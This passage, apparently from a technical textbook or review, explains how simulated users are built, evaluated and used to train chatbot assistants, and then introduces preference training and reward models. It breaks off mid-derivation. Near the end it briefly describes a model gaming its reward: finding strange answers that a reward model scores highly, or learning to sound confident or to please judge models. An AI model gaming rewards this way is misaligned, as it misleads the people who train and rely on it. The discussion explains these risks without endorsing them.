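The Dutch conversations made up 85 percent of the data for fine-tuning GEITje 7B, a version of Mistral 7B with extra training on Dutch text. Its average score on seven Dutch language tests fell from 35.2 to 31.7 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 35.4 after preference training. Vanroy cautions that these tests don't measure how well a model writes Dutch. Mistral 7B averaged 39.1, though its Dutch was much less usable in practice.

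The project can't show whether the personas helped, because it did not train a comparison model without them. The designer also chose their descriptions and proportions by judgement, not from a count of who uses Dutch chatbots.

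## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

An ordinary assistant model imitates users poorly. When researchers prompt it to play a user, it writes longer, politer and more complete messages than people do, which usually makes the other model's task easier. Models trained on real users' messages sound more like people, but they can be worse at following instructions.

### WildChat, a public record of real conversations

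Checking a simulated user requires real conversations, which AI companies rarely publish. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected some by offering free access to ChatGPT. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face's website, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to let the team collect their chats and then confirm that the team could publish them. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

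The messages are much messier than UltraChat's. One user wrote "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without saying what they wanted to know. Another wanted to know whether it is wrong to feel depressed, then asked for code for a web page that splits a bill. About 59 percent of the conversations ended after one exchange.

About 22 percent of the conversations came from the United States, 16 percent from Russia and 10 percent from China. Slightly more than half the turns are in English. In a sample of conversations, 62 percent of the opening requests were for help with writing and only 7 percent were about code, although Zhao and colleagues warned that coding questions might be too common because a site like Hugging Face mainly attracts people who work with computers. Anonymity probably had a larger effect than the site's audience. Two automatic filters together flagged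 10.5 percent of users' messages as toxic, most of them sexual.

WildChat doesn't include users' ages or occupations, and it leaves out people who were content with an ordinary ChatGPT account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users are overrepresented, but still describes it as probably the best public dataset of its kind.

A later release, which *Worth the Wait?* (2026) also draws on, continues to July 2025. It has 3.2 million conversations, not counting 1.5 million that were removed because filters flagged them as toxic. Much of the new material isn't conversation, however. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge spikes in traffic to repeated prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about a million English conversations and had 248,000 left after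 filtering out repeated phrasing. The data is also of little use for studying how people use a chatbot over time, because nearly 95 percent of the users have only one conversation, according to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026).

### Training a model to write the user's turns

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) used WildChat to train WildLlama, a model that predicts both the user's messages and the assistant's answers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM, a Microsoft model trained with the usual loss mask reversed, so that it predicts only the user's messages.

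They prepared the data in three steps:

1. They took WildChat's English conversations and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. They assigned each user's conversations to either training or testing, so that the tests would involve new people.
2. GPT-4o read each conversation and summarised the user's intent in general terms.
3. They turned a conversation with K user messages into K + 1 training examples. In the first K, the model predicts the next user message. In the last, it predicts a special token that ends the conversation.

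If g is the intent, the model writes its next message like this:

u_{t+1} ~ p_θ( · | g, u_1, a_1, …, u_t, a_t )

The formula for UltraChat's simulated user is almost the same, with a prompt c in place of g. The difference is that Naous and colleagues trained their model's parameters θ on what real people wrote next.

Researchers need an intent to direct the simulator to the task they want to test, but it has to be fairly vague, because the simulator just repeats an intent that contains every detail. For someone who wants a birthday poem for a colleague who loves fishing, a suitable intent might be "get a short poem for a colleague", which leaves the simulator to supply the rest. The simulator ends the chat with a special token because people usually leave without saying goodbye.

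### UserLM against role-playing simulators

Naous and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter version of UserLM with assistants prompted to act as users. They told the assistants to write short messages, make occasional typing errors and spread details over several turns. The table shows the results for UserLM and GPT-4o, with people's scores where the team could calculate them.

| Test | UserLM-8B | GPT-4o as user | People |
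|---|---|---|---|
| Unique words in first turns | 94.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Word overlap with the stated intent (lower is better) | 2.7% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation where the person did (F1) | 63.5 | 1.4 | – |
| AI-text detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 80.2% | 3.3% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 94.0% | 38.9% | – |
| Keeping to the intent | 94.7% | 71.0% | – |

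The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the model's endings that were correct, with recall R, the share of real endings that it caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It reaches 100 when both are perfect. GPT-4o hardly ever ended a conversation at the right point. UserLM did far better but still made many mistakes. Some of these are unavoidable, because a person may stop typing for reasons unrelated to the conversation, such as their bus arriving.

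To test whether a simulator stays in the user's role, the researchers gave it a conversation in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator failed if it offered one. GPT-4o did so in 61 percent of cases, exchanging roles with the assistant as also happened in UltraChat. The researchers didn't give people this test, and some would surely have guessed, so a perfect score isn't necessarily the most human one.

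USP-8B, an earlier simulator trained on a different collection of real conversations, kept to its role and intent slightly better than UserLM. The benefit therefore seems to come more from training on real users' messages than from the details of Microsoft's method, except in ending conversations, where USP-8B scored only 21.3.

### Why better assistants made worse users

Developers train an assistant to write complete, well-organised answers and to go along with what the user wants. Users do nearly the opposite. They lead the conversation, leave things out because typing is a chore, and insist on their original request when the assistant suggests something else. Prompting the assistant to act as a user therefore works against most of its post-training.

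Naous and colleagues tested this by training UserLM from different starting points and measuring perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. UserLM predicted people's messages better when it started from a base model than from an assistant. Of the versions that started from assistants, the larger did worse, with a perplexity of 27.3 against 18.5 for the smaller.

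The paper describes this as a surprising rule that better assistants make worse simulators, but its own results are more mixed. GPT-4o scored 39 percent at staying in role, against 80 percent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but it did better on three of the six tests in the table. The larger of two Llama assistants also beat the smaller on three, though two of those leads were tiny. The evidence supports the weaker claim that improving a model as an assistant doesn't reliably improve it as a simulated user.

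### GPT-4o's lower task score

The choice of simulator can change how capable an assistant appears. Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an assistant to simulated users on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. It solved 74.6 percent of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM did.

UserLM varied its wording and pace more than GPT-4o did when playing the user. Its conversations ranged from 2.1 to 6.7 turns on average, against 4.0 to 5.4 for GPT-4o. A realistic test should include this kind of difficulty. But UserLM also passed on only about 76 percent of the information in the task, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4o, and an assistant can't be blamed for missing a requirement that the user never mentioned. UserLM also often invented demands, such as a ban on Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions.

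Since no people attempted these tasks with GPT-4o, the experiment can't show which score is closer to the truth.

### Simulated customers compared with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users in customer service. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders for a simulated customer. They gave the same 165 tasks to 451 people and 31 simulators, all interacting with the same agent.

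The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of cases with people and at a higher rate, up to 77.8 percent, with most general-purpose simulators. Differences in the transcripts may explain the gap. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1 percent were short and 49 percent were polite, compared with 29 percent and 15 percent of people's. Simulators tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators more often tried another approach.

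To summarise such differences, the team calculated a similarity score for each behaviour. If its rate is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's short messages, that gives 100 · 2 · 1 / (1 + 29), or about 7. The team averaged four groups of these scores together with a score for task outcomes and a score for how the simulated customers rated the service. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

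UserLM scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It also put nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details in each message as people did, and it expressed certainty in 10.6 percent of its turns, compared with 1 percent for people. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to UserLM's trouble with complex instructions rather than to realistic behaviour. The same weakness may explain part of GPT-4o's drop to 57.4 percent in Microsoft's experiment.

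The team also tried to fix a role-playing simulator by adding a description of the observed differences to its prompt. In a trial with 50 tasks, some behaviours became more like people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The human results also have limits. The participants were playing customers from a script, so no real order or flight was at stake. A conversation counted as successful if the shop's or airline's database ended in the expected state, but people judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed this test to be successful. These problems affect the absolute success rates more than the comparison, because the tasks and scoring were the same for everyone.

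### What 24 simulators missed and invented

Averages can hide how varied real users are. If half of them write one line and half write a page, a simulator that always writes half a page has the right average but writes like none of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole distributions of behaviour.

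They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user made requests, gave background, responded to answers and so on. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P is the share of real users in each cluster and Q the share of simulated ones, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

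JS(P, Q) = ½ D_KL( P ‖ M ) + ½ D_KL( Q ‖ M ), where M = (P + Q)/2

It is zero when simulated users fall into every cluster as often as real ones. These are some of the results:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion, a trained simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
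| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B, mixed at random | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulators differed much more from real users than real users differed from one another. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced people's habit of rejecting a solution and asking for another, but not their terse, commanding messages. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely expressed.

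UserLM came closest to real users on writing, but it had trained on WildChat, so the test favoured it. HumanLM-opinion was among the best on coding but scored only 46.9 in the customer-service study, which suggests that a simulator's realism in one setting is a poor guide to its realism in another.

Mixing two simulators sometimes helped, particularly when they behaved differently from each other, but the gains were small. Part of the remaining gap may come from the difference in assistants. WildChat's users talked to OpenAI's models from 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. Real people might also behave differently with a newer model.

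### Prompting and retraining a simulated searcher

In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested how much more realistic a better prompt can make a simulated user. Their simulator, which asks questions of a conversational search system, wrote 37.5 words per message by default, compared with 12.8 for the people in their research data.

They trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured its success by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen simulated message a higher "simulated" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The classifier reached 0.88 on the default simulator. The team tried a short handwritten instruction, examples of real messages and a program that repeatedly revised the prompt, but none brought the AUC below about 0.85. The revised prompt shortened the messages to 11 words.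 It also made 39 percent of them polite, compared with 12 percent of real messages.

Fine-tuning a small model on real messages lowered the AUC to 0.45. Three human judges, who each saw 30 pairs of dialogues, picked out the default simulator 28 to 30 times but the fine-tuned one only 4 to 11 times. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user, but guessing would give about 15 correct answers. A judge who is right only 4 times out of 30 is consistently mistaking the simulator for the person, so some difference must remain.

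The experiment covers one narrow kind of conversation, and the organisers of a research competition wrote its "real" messages. But *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports a similar pattern with real customers. Fine-tuned models with at most a billion parameters could imitate them well, while prompted GPT-4o-mini scored very low with both human judges and a classifier.

### What measures of realism leave out

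UserLM's perplexity on conversations from PRISM, a dataset it had not trained on, was 7.4, against 36.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant, which shows that it had learned how people phrase things. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of a real person's message, given the real conversation before it. In use, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier messages, and small departures from how a person would write can accumulate. Despite its low perplexity, UserLM did not behave reliably when it played a customer.

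AI-text detectors have a different weakness. Naous and colleagues note that they mainly learn to recognise text that assistants write. A high score therefore means that a message doesn't sound like an assistant, but not necessarily that it sounds like a user. The detector also needs enough text, so the team had to limit this test to messages of 50 to 200 tokens, which excludes many real messages because they are shorter.

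Low word overlap with the intent is supposed to show that a simulator uses its own words and reveals details gradually, but a simulator that wandered off the subject would also score well. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw text of conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, all the simulators looked close to real users, because people and simulators use similar vocabulary when they discuss the same task.

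*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested the measures by planting ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults. The index from the customer-service study detected none, although it was designed for a different kind of task. One set's best measure almost always scored groups of users who approved broken work above groups of normal users.

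The researchers' own measures caught all ten faults, but the researchers had also chosen the faults. Their comparison of average behaviour still missed simulated users who stopped too early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than people do and cutting its conversations short made the averages look more realistic. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) makes the related point that a simulator can match people on average without producing a single usable conversation, and it recommends checking each conversation for both accuracy and naturalness.

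### How realistic a simulator needs to be

A common reply is that a simulation "does not need to be perfect in order to be useful" (*User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, 2025). This is true for some purposes, and AutoSim provides good evidence for it.

The simulator in that study also judged search results, and the team used its judgements to rank twelve search systems. They compared this ranking with one based on human assessors using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. On two of three test collections τ was 0.91, which means that about 63 of the 66 pairs were in the same order and 3 were reversed. The ranking came from the model's ability to recognise a relevant passage, so it didn't depend on realistic messages. The ranking was less reliable when systems were close in quality.

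The same unrealistic simulator worked poorly for estimating how well a system serves people. On the harder test questions, real users' searches found nothing relevant 86 percent of the time. In 57 percent of those cases, the default simulator's wordier search found something relevant, which hid most of the failures. The fine-tuned simulator's search did so in only 14 percent.

A simulator that looks human isn't necessarily useful for testing either. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared simple programs that imitate how people click on search results. A classifier could tell two of them from real users about equally well, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92. But one ranked search systems well, with a τ of 0.82, while the other ignored relevance and scored 0.07. Across 48 runs, how easily the classifier could identify a simulator had almost no correlation with the quality of its rankings. Clicks are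 much simpler than conversation, but the result is a reason to check a simulator's usefulness separately from its realism.

How much realism matters therefore depends on the use. A crude simulator is often enough to show which of two very different agents is better. But estimating how often an agent will fail with impatient or confused customers requires a simulator that reproduces how those customers behave, and none tested so far can be trusted to do so. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

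## Does a more realistic simulated user make a better assistant?

In the most direct test so far, people preferred an assistant trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages. Training against a role-playing simulator made no measurable difference to their preferences. Two other teams improved assistants for real people using role-playing simulators, but they used rewards more specific than a general helpfulness score.

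### Practising on simulated conversations

In reinforcement learning against a simulated user, the assistant talks with the simulator and a judge model scores the conversation. Training then makes the assistant's replies in high-scoring conversations more probable, but doesn't change the simulator.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Joseph Suh and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, uses this method to measure how useful a simulator is. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against different simulators, keeping the judges, rubric and training algorithm the same.

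As in the work on UserLM, each conversation has an intent, a short summary of what a real WildChat user wanted. The simulator and the judges see it, but the assistant doesn't. Suppose someone types "make my cover letter better" and wants it to fit on half a page. A judge that knows the intent can mark down a longer, more polished letter that might otherwise get full marks, so the assistant scores higher by asking about length or by picking up hints in later messages.

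Two judge models each gave a score from 0 to 10, based on how well the assistant met the intent and how useful and clear it was. The reward r was their average. The algorithm, GRPO, had the assistant hold five conversations from the same starting point and compared their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the five rewards and σ is their standard deviation. If the rewards are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the best conversation gets about +1.6 and the worst about −1.4. Training makes the replies in the best conversation more probable and those in the worst less probable. Every reply in a conversation gets the same credit, even a poor reply in a good conversation. One training run used about 100,000 conversations of up to five rounds and took three days on eight processors.

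### Four simulators and the problem of a predictable user

All four simulators in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- **Full role-play:** the model follows a prompt to act as a user and writes every message, including the first. The prompt comes from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) and asks for vague early requests and occasional mistakes.
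- **Role-play with a real opening:** a WildChat user's actual first message starts the conversation, and the model writes the rest.
- **Role-play with personas:** this adds a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of asking side questions.
- **Trained simulator:** the team fine-tuned the model on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It also starts from a real first message.

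The user is the assistant's environment, because the user's replies determine which situation the assistant faces next. A role-playing simulator tends to reply in much the same cooperative way each time, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations and seldom has to recover when someone ignores its question or rephrases a request confusingly. A real user can take the conversation outside that range within a turn or two.

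To check this, Suh and colleagues tested each finished assistant with each simulator. With full role-play as the user, the assistant trained on full role-play scored 88.5 out of 100, and the one trained with the trained simulator scored 88.7. With the trained simulator as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. The gap was just as wide with another trained simulator, built from later WildChat conversations, that neither assistant had trained with.

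An assistant's score from the simulated users it trained with is therefore poor evidence that it will serve people well. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), for example, trained a home assistant on ratings from simulated residents, and their average rating rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. Graduate students judged about 90 percent of the simulated ratings reasonable, which supports the simulator but doesn't test the assistant on people.

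### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. At each turn, participants saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns. The team compared three assistants, counting a tie as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
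|---|---|---|
| Full role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained simulator against full role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

("Untrained" here means the original Qwen assistant, before this extra training.)

A 58 percent win rate over the original assistant is a clear but modest improvement. Participants often described the winning replies as personal and natural, though some found them too long. Participants liked how thorough the assistant trained on full role-play was, but often called it stiff.

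The design has a weakness as a test of conversation. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had chosen, so each often had to follow up on the other's work. An assistant that asked a question in order to write something better later would get little credit for asking.

### Results on real users' requests

The evaluation also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from WildChat conversations that were not in the public release. Each assistant receives a real conversation up to a user's message and writes the next reply. Three judge models, different from those used in training, then check the reply against a list of about eleven requirements written for that task. The assistant that meets more requirements wins the comparison.

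| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Full role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play with a real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Trained simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The real opening message alone accounts for more than a third of the difference in requirements met between full role-play and the trained simulator. The human study compared only those two, so participants' preference may have come partly from training on real opening messages rather than from realistic follow-ups. WildBench results suggest that the follow-ups matter too, because the trained simulator still beat role-play with a real opening message 60 percent of the time.

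The trained simulator's advantage over full role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by role-playing tasks and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. Practice with a realistic user doesn't teach it the mathematics or programming it needs.

Enlarging the trained simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant from 68.4 to 75.0 percent, although going from 7 to 14 billion had made almost no difference. For role-play with personas, newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave win rates of 60.0 and 63.3 percent, against 61.3 percent for the original model. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from scale here, which is slightly too strong, because the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter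 role-player beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 53.3 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. But any benefit was small, so using a more capable model for role-play evidently didn't make the simulated user much more useful.

They also looked for measures of realism that predict whether a simulator will produce a better assistant. Ending conversations at the right point, matching people's message lengths and staying close in meaning to what the person actually wrote were each loosely correlated with better assistants, but matching people's word length or capitalisation was not. With so few simulators to compare, these results only hint at which measures to trust.

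### How far the result extends

The assistants were small by current standards. The team repeated the WildBench experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and the simulators ranked in the same order, but both assistants came from the Qwen2.5 family and all the conversations were in English. The rewards came from judge models, so the assistants could also have learned to write answers that judge models score highly. Testing with different judges reduces this problem, and the human study reduces it further.

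The simulator can also become less realistic as training goes on, because it learned how people respond to older versions of ChatGPT, and the assistant gradually starts writing replies unlike any in that data. The simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so the program had to detect this and sample again.

The margins of error don't include variation between training runs, because the team trained each combination of simulator and assistant only once. In a related experiment, *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a spread of 6.1 points between three runs of one configuration. The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance because the results matched at two sizes, but smaller differences in the table could be.

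In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison at Google and found a much smaller gap between role-play and trained simulators. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant against 4-billion-parameter simulators, using real opening messages throughout. The share of WildBench requirements met rose from 28.8 percent to 39.8 percent with role-play and 40.6 percent with an ordinary trained simulator, so training against any simulator mattered far more than which one. At Berkeley, the same assistant reached 37.8 and 42.9 percent respectively. The Google team rewarded each reply separately and used smaller simulators from a different model family, any of which could explain the smaller gap.

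The team was most interested in a simulator that also supplies the reward. Before writing each message, this simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. An assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4 percent of the requirements, compared with 41.1 percent for one trained with the same simulator and a separate judge, and training took less than half the computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the private evaluations in the training data by guessing what WildChat's users thought. On a separate set of conversations that people had rated, the simulator's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing simulator of the same size. Naous and colleagues did not test the finished assistants on people.

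### Where role-playing users were good enough

*CollabLLM* seems to contradict the Berkeley result. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, then had 201 people write documents with an assistant for at least eight turns. Compared with people using the original model, those using the trained assistant were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time. The Berkeley researchers later reused *CollabLLM*'s role-play prompt, rubric and much of its study design, but found no benefit from full role-play.

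The rewards differed, however. For each possible reply, *CollabLLM*'s program simulates the next few turns and scores the conversation that results:

R = task score − min(λ · tokens, 1) + interactivity score

For documents, the task score measures similarity to a target article. The middle term penalises long conversations, and λ sets how heavily. A judge model also scores how engaging the assistant is. This reward gives the assistant a direct reason to ask questions and keep conversations short, whereas Berkeley's judges gave one score for general helpfulness. The two studies also used assistants of different sizes, and *CollabLLM*'s participants each rated a single assistant instead of choosing between two replies. Any of these differences could have produced the disagreement. Wu and colleagues didn't try a trained simulator, so their assistant might have done better still with one.

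The trained assistant also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a set of questions it had not trained on, it asked in 53 percent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 percent for the original model. But it answered only 72 percent of clear questions without asking, down from 90 percent.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a clearer reason why role-play can be enough. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to fifteen details in each and turned the rest into a short request. A role-playing simulator with the full description answered the assistant's questions, and the assistant then wrote its own description for an image generator. The reward was the share of the k hidden details that it had recovered:

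r = (1/k) · Σ χ_i(y)

y is the assistant's description, and χ_i is 1 if a judge model finds detail i in it and 0 otherwise. With simulated users, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without any questions, the share stayed near 14 percent, so the assistant had learned to ask about the details rather than guess them.

The trained assistant also did better with people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote their own request and answered as many questions as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 with the original, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The conversation improved the generated image's similarity to the photograph by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.009 with the original, on a scale where identical images score 1. The first gain is nearly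 twice the second, but both are small.

In this task, the simulator only has to answer questions correctly from a description. Its excessive politeness hardly matters, because the reward counts recovered details. In open-ended writing, much of what the assistant has to learn is how people react to a draft, and it could learn the wrong reactions from an unrealistic simulator. That would explain the Berkeley result but not *CollabLLM*'s, because people wrote documents in the *CollabLLM* study too. *CollabLLM*'s more specific rewards may have made up for an unrealistic simulated user, but neither study tested this.

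### Making the simulated user more difficult

M R and colleagues made simulated users less cooperative by having them stop answering after a random number of questions. When tested with such users, the assistant trained on them recovered 65.9 percent of the hidden details, slightly less than the 69.1 percent recovered by the assistant trained on patient users.

Bao and colleagues tried something similar with agents that use tools to serve customers. They replaced each sentence in a simulated customer's replies with "[inaudible]" at a fixed probability, leaving the customer's knowledge and goals unchanged. On a retail benchmark, masking 40 percent of sentences reduced the success rate of an agent trained with normal customers from 53.9 to 41.2 percent, while an agent trained with masked customers succeeded 39.2 percent of the time. On a booking benchmark, the two agents did almost equally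 well. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often but had little effect on success.

The standard algorithm may be part of the problem, because it gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. Bao and colleagues had the agent note what the task needed and what was still missing, then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same point. With this change, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained on masked customers scored 76.8 percent with them on the booking benchmark, compared with 72.0 percent for the standard method. These tests used only simulated customers. Random masking is also more like a bad phone line than a person forgetting to mention something.

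### Learning from conversations without a simulator

Training a simulator requires a large collection of real conversations, which a developer could also use to train the assistant directly. Suh and colleagues tested this by cutting real conversations off after a user's message and rewarding the assistant for its next reply alone. On WildBench, the resulting assistant won 49.3 percent of its comparisons with the one trained with the simulator, which is effectively a draw. This method has an advantage on WildBench, because the benchmark also tests only the next reply. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained with the simulator scored higher with all five, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. No human raters compared the two assistants, so the evidence that the simulator adds anything beyond the real conversations is weak.

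Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, also avoid simulating a user's reactions. They first measured how much worse a model answers a request in a conversation than the same request alone. Their test puts up to seven related exchanges before a request from AlpacaEval, with every request worded to make sense alone. GPT-4.1 then compares the model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the request by itself. A win rate of 50 percent means the conversation made no difference. Olmo 3 7B scored 38.9 percent, GPT-5 Chat 40.2 percent and Qwen3 8B 53.2 percent, so even strong models can have the problem, but not all models do.

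To make training data, the team took a real first request from WildChat and had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases of it or related questions. A program put these before the original request, and a model answered each message in turn. In self-talk, the more common method, a model playing the user reads each answer before writing the next message. Here the user messages were written in advance, so they don't respond to the model's answers, but the conversation can't drift off the subject.

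The team trained Olmo 3 7B on such conversations, through either further SFT or preference training. The table also includes IFEval, a standard test of following precise instructions, and MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge.

| Training data | Win rate against own single-turn answer | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SFT | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 stacked conversations | 42.9% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
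| With 10,000 stacked and self-talk conversations | 41.9% | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| The same mixture, cut to one turn | 40.2% | 73.0 | 59.7 |
| Original preference training | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 10,000 stacked conversations | 41.2% | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| With 10,000 stacked and self-talk conversations | 40.9% | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| The same mixture, cut to one turn | 38.9% | 83.4 | 68.0 |

Stacked conversations did at least as well as the mixture with self-talk, so having the simulated user react to the assistant's answers brought no visible benefit here. In SFT, the new data improved conversation but damaged both other abilities. Preference training mostly avoided this damage, perhaps because it depends less on the absolute quality of the answers. Graf and colleagues recommend it for that reason.

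The shortened versions show that much of the gain didn't come from multi-turn practice. In SFT, the mixture cut to a single turn still produced about 10 of the 12 points. The longer conversations made more of a difference on a second measure, which compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, both in conversation and for single requests. After SFT on the shortened data, the model scored 8.6 points lower in conversation than on single requests, and after SFT on the full mixture it scored 4.9 points lower. In preference training, doubling the mixture to 20,000 conversations raised the win rate in the table's first column to 44.2 percent, so the model still usually answered better without a conversation before the request.

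## What do later training stages add to imitation?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to copy answers that someone else wrote. In the later stages, the model usually writes its own answers, people or judge models decide which are better, and training makes the better answers more probable. This gives the model feedback on its own mistakes, but it also trains the model to match its judges' preferences.

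### Why copying good answers is not enough

During SFT, the model predicts each token of an example answer from the correct words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own words. If it has just written that Australia's capital is Sydney, it needs to correct itself, but example answers rarely contain such a mistake.

The SFT loss also doesn't measure truth, so it penalizes a low probability for the right digit in a drug dose no more than an equally low probability for a suitable adjective.

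Feedback on the model's own answers addresses both problems, and it is often easier to give than an example. Most people can tell which of two wedding speeches is better, even if they could write neither. This advantage shrinks when quality is hard to judge. A reader who can't follow a long legal argument may choose the more confident version, and training then rewards the model for sounding confident.

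### Turning comparisons into a score

Preference training starts with pairs of answers to the same request and a record of which one the rater chose. In the older method, the developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a language model altered to produce a single number r for each answer. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that a rater will choose the first answer:

P(better answer chosen) = σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

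The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

| Reward gap | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Only the difference between two answers' rewards matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so they produced between 6 and 36 comparisons per request.

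### Raising the score without drifting too far

The developer then has the assistant answer new requests, scores the answers with the reward model and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. But the reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and the assistant may discover strange answers that get high scores and that people would dislike. To reduce this risk, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

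E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( p_θ(y|x) ‖ p_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the request, y is the answer, p_θ is the model in training and p_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. E is the average over requests and answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model is 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to write an answer and β is 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 units of reward.

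This objective has an exact solution:

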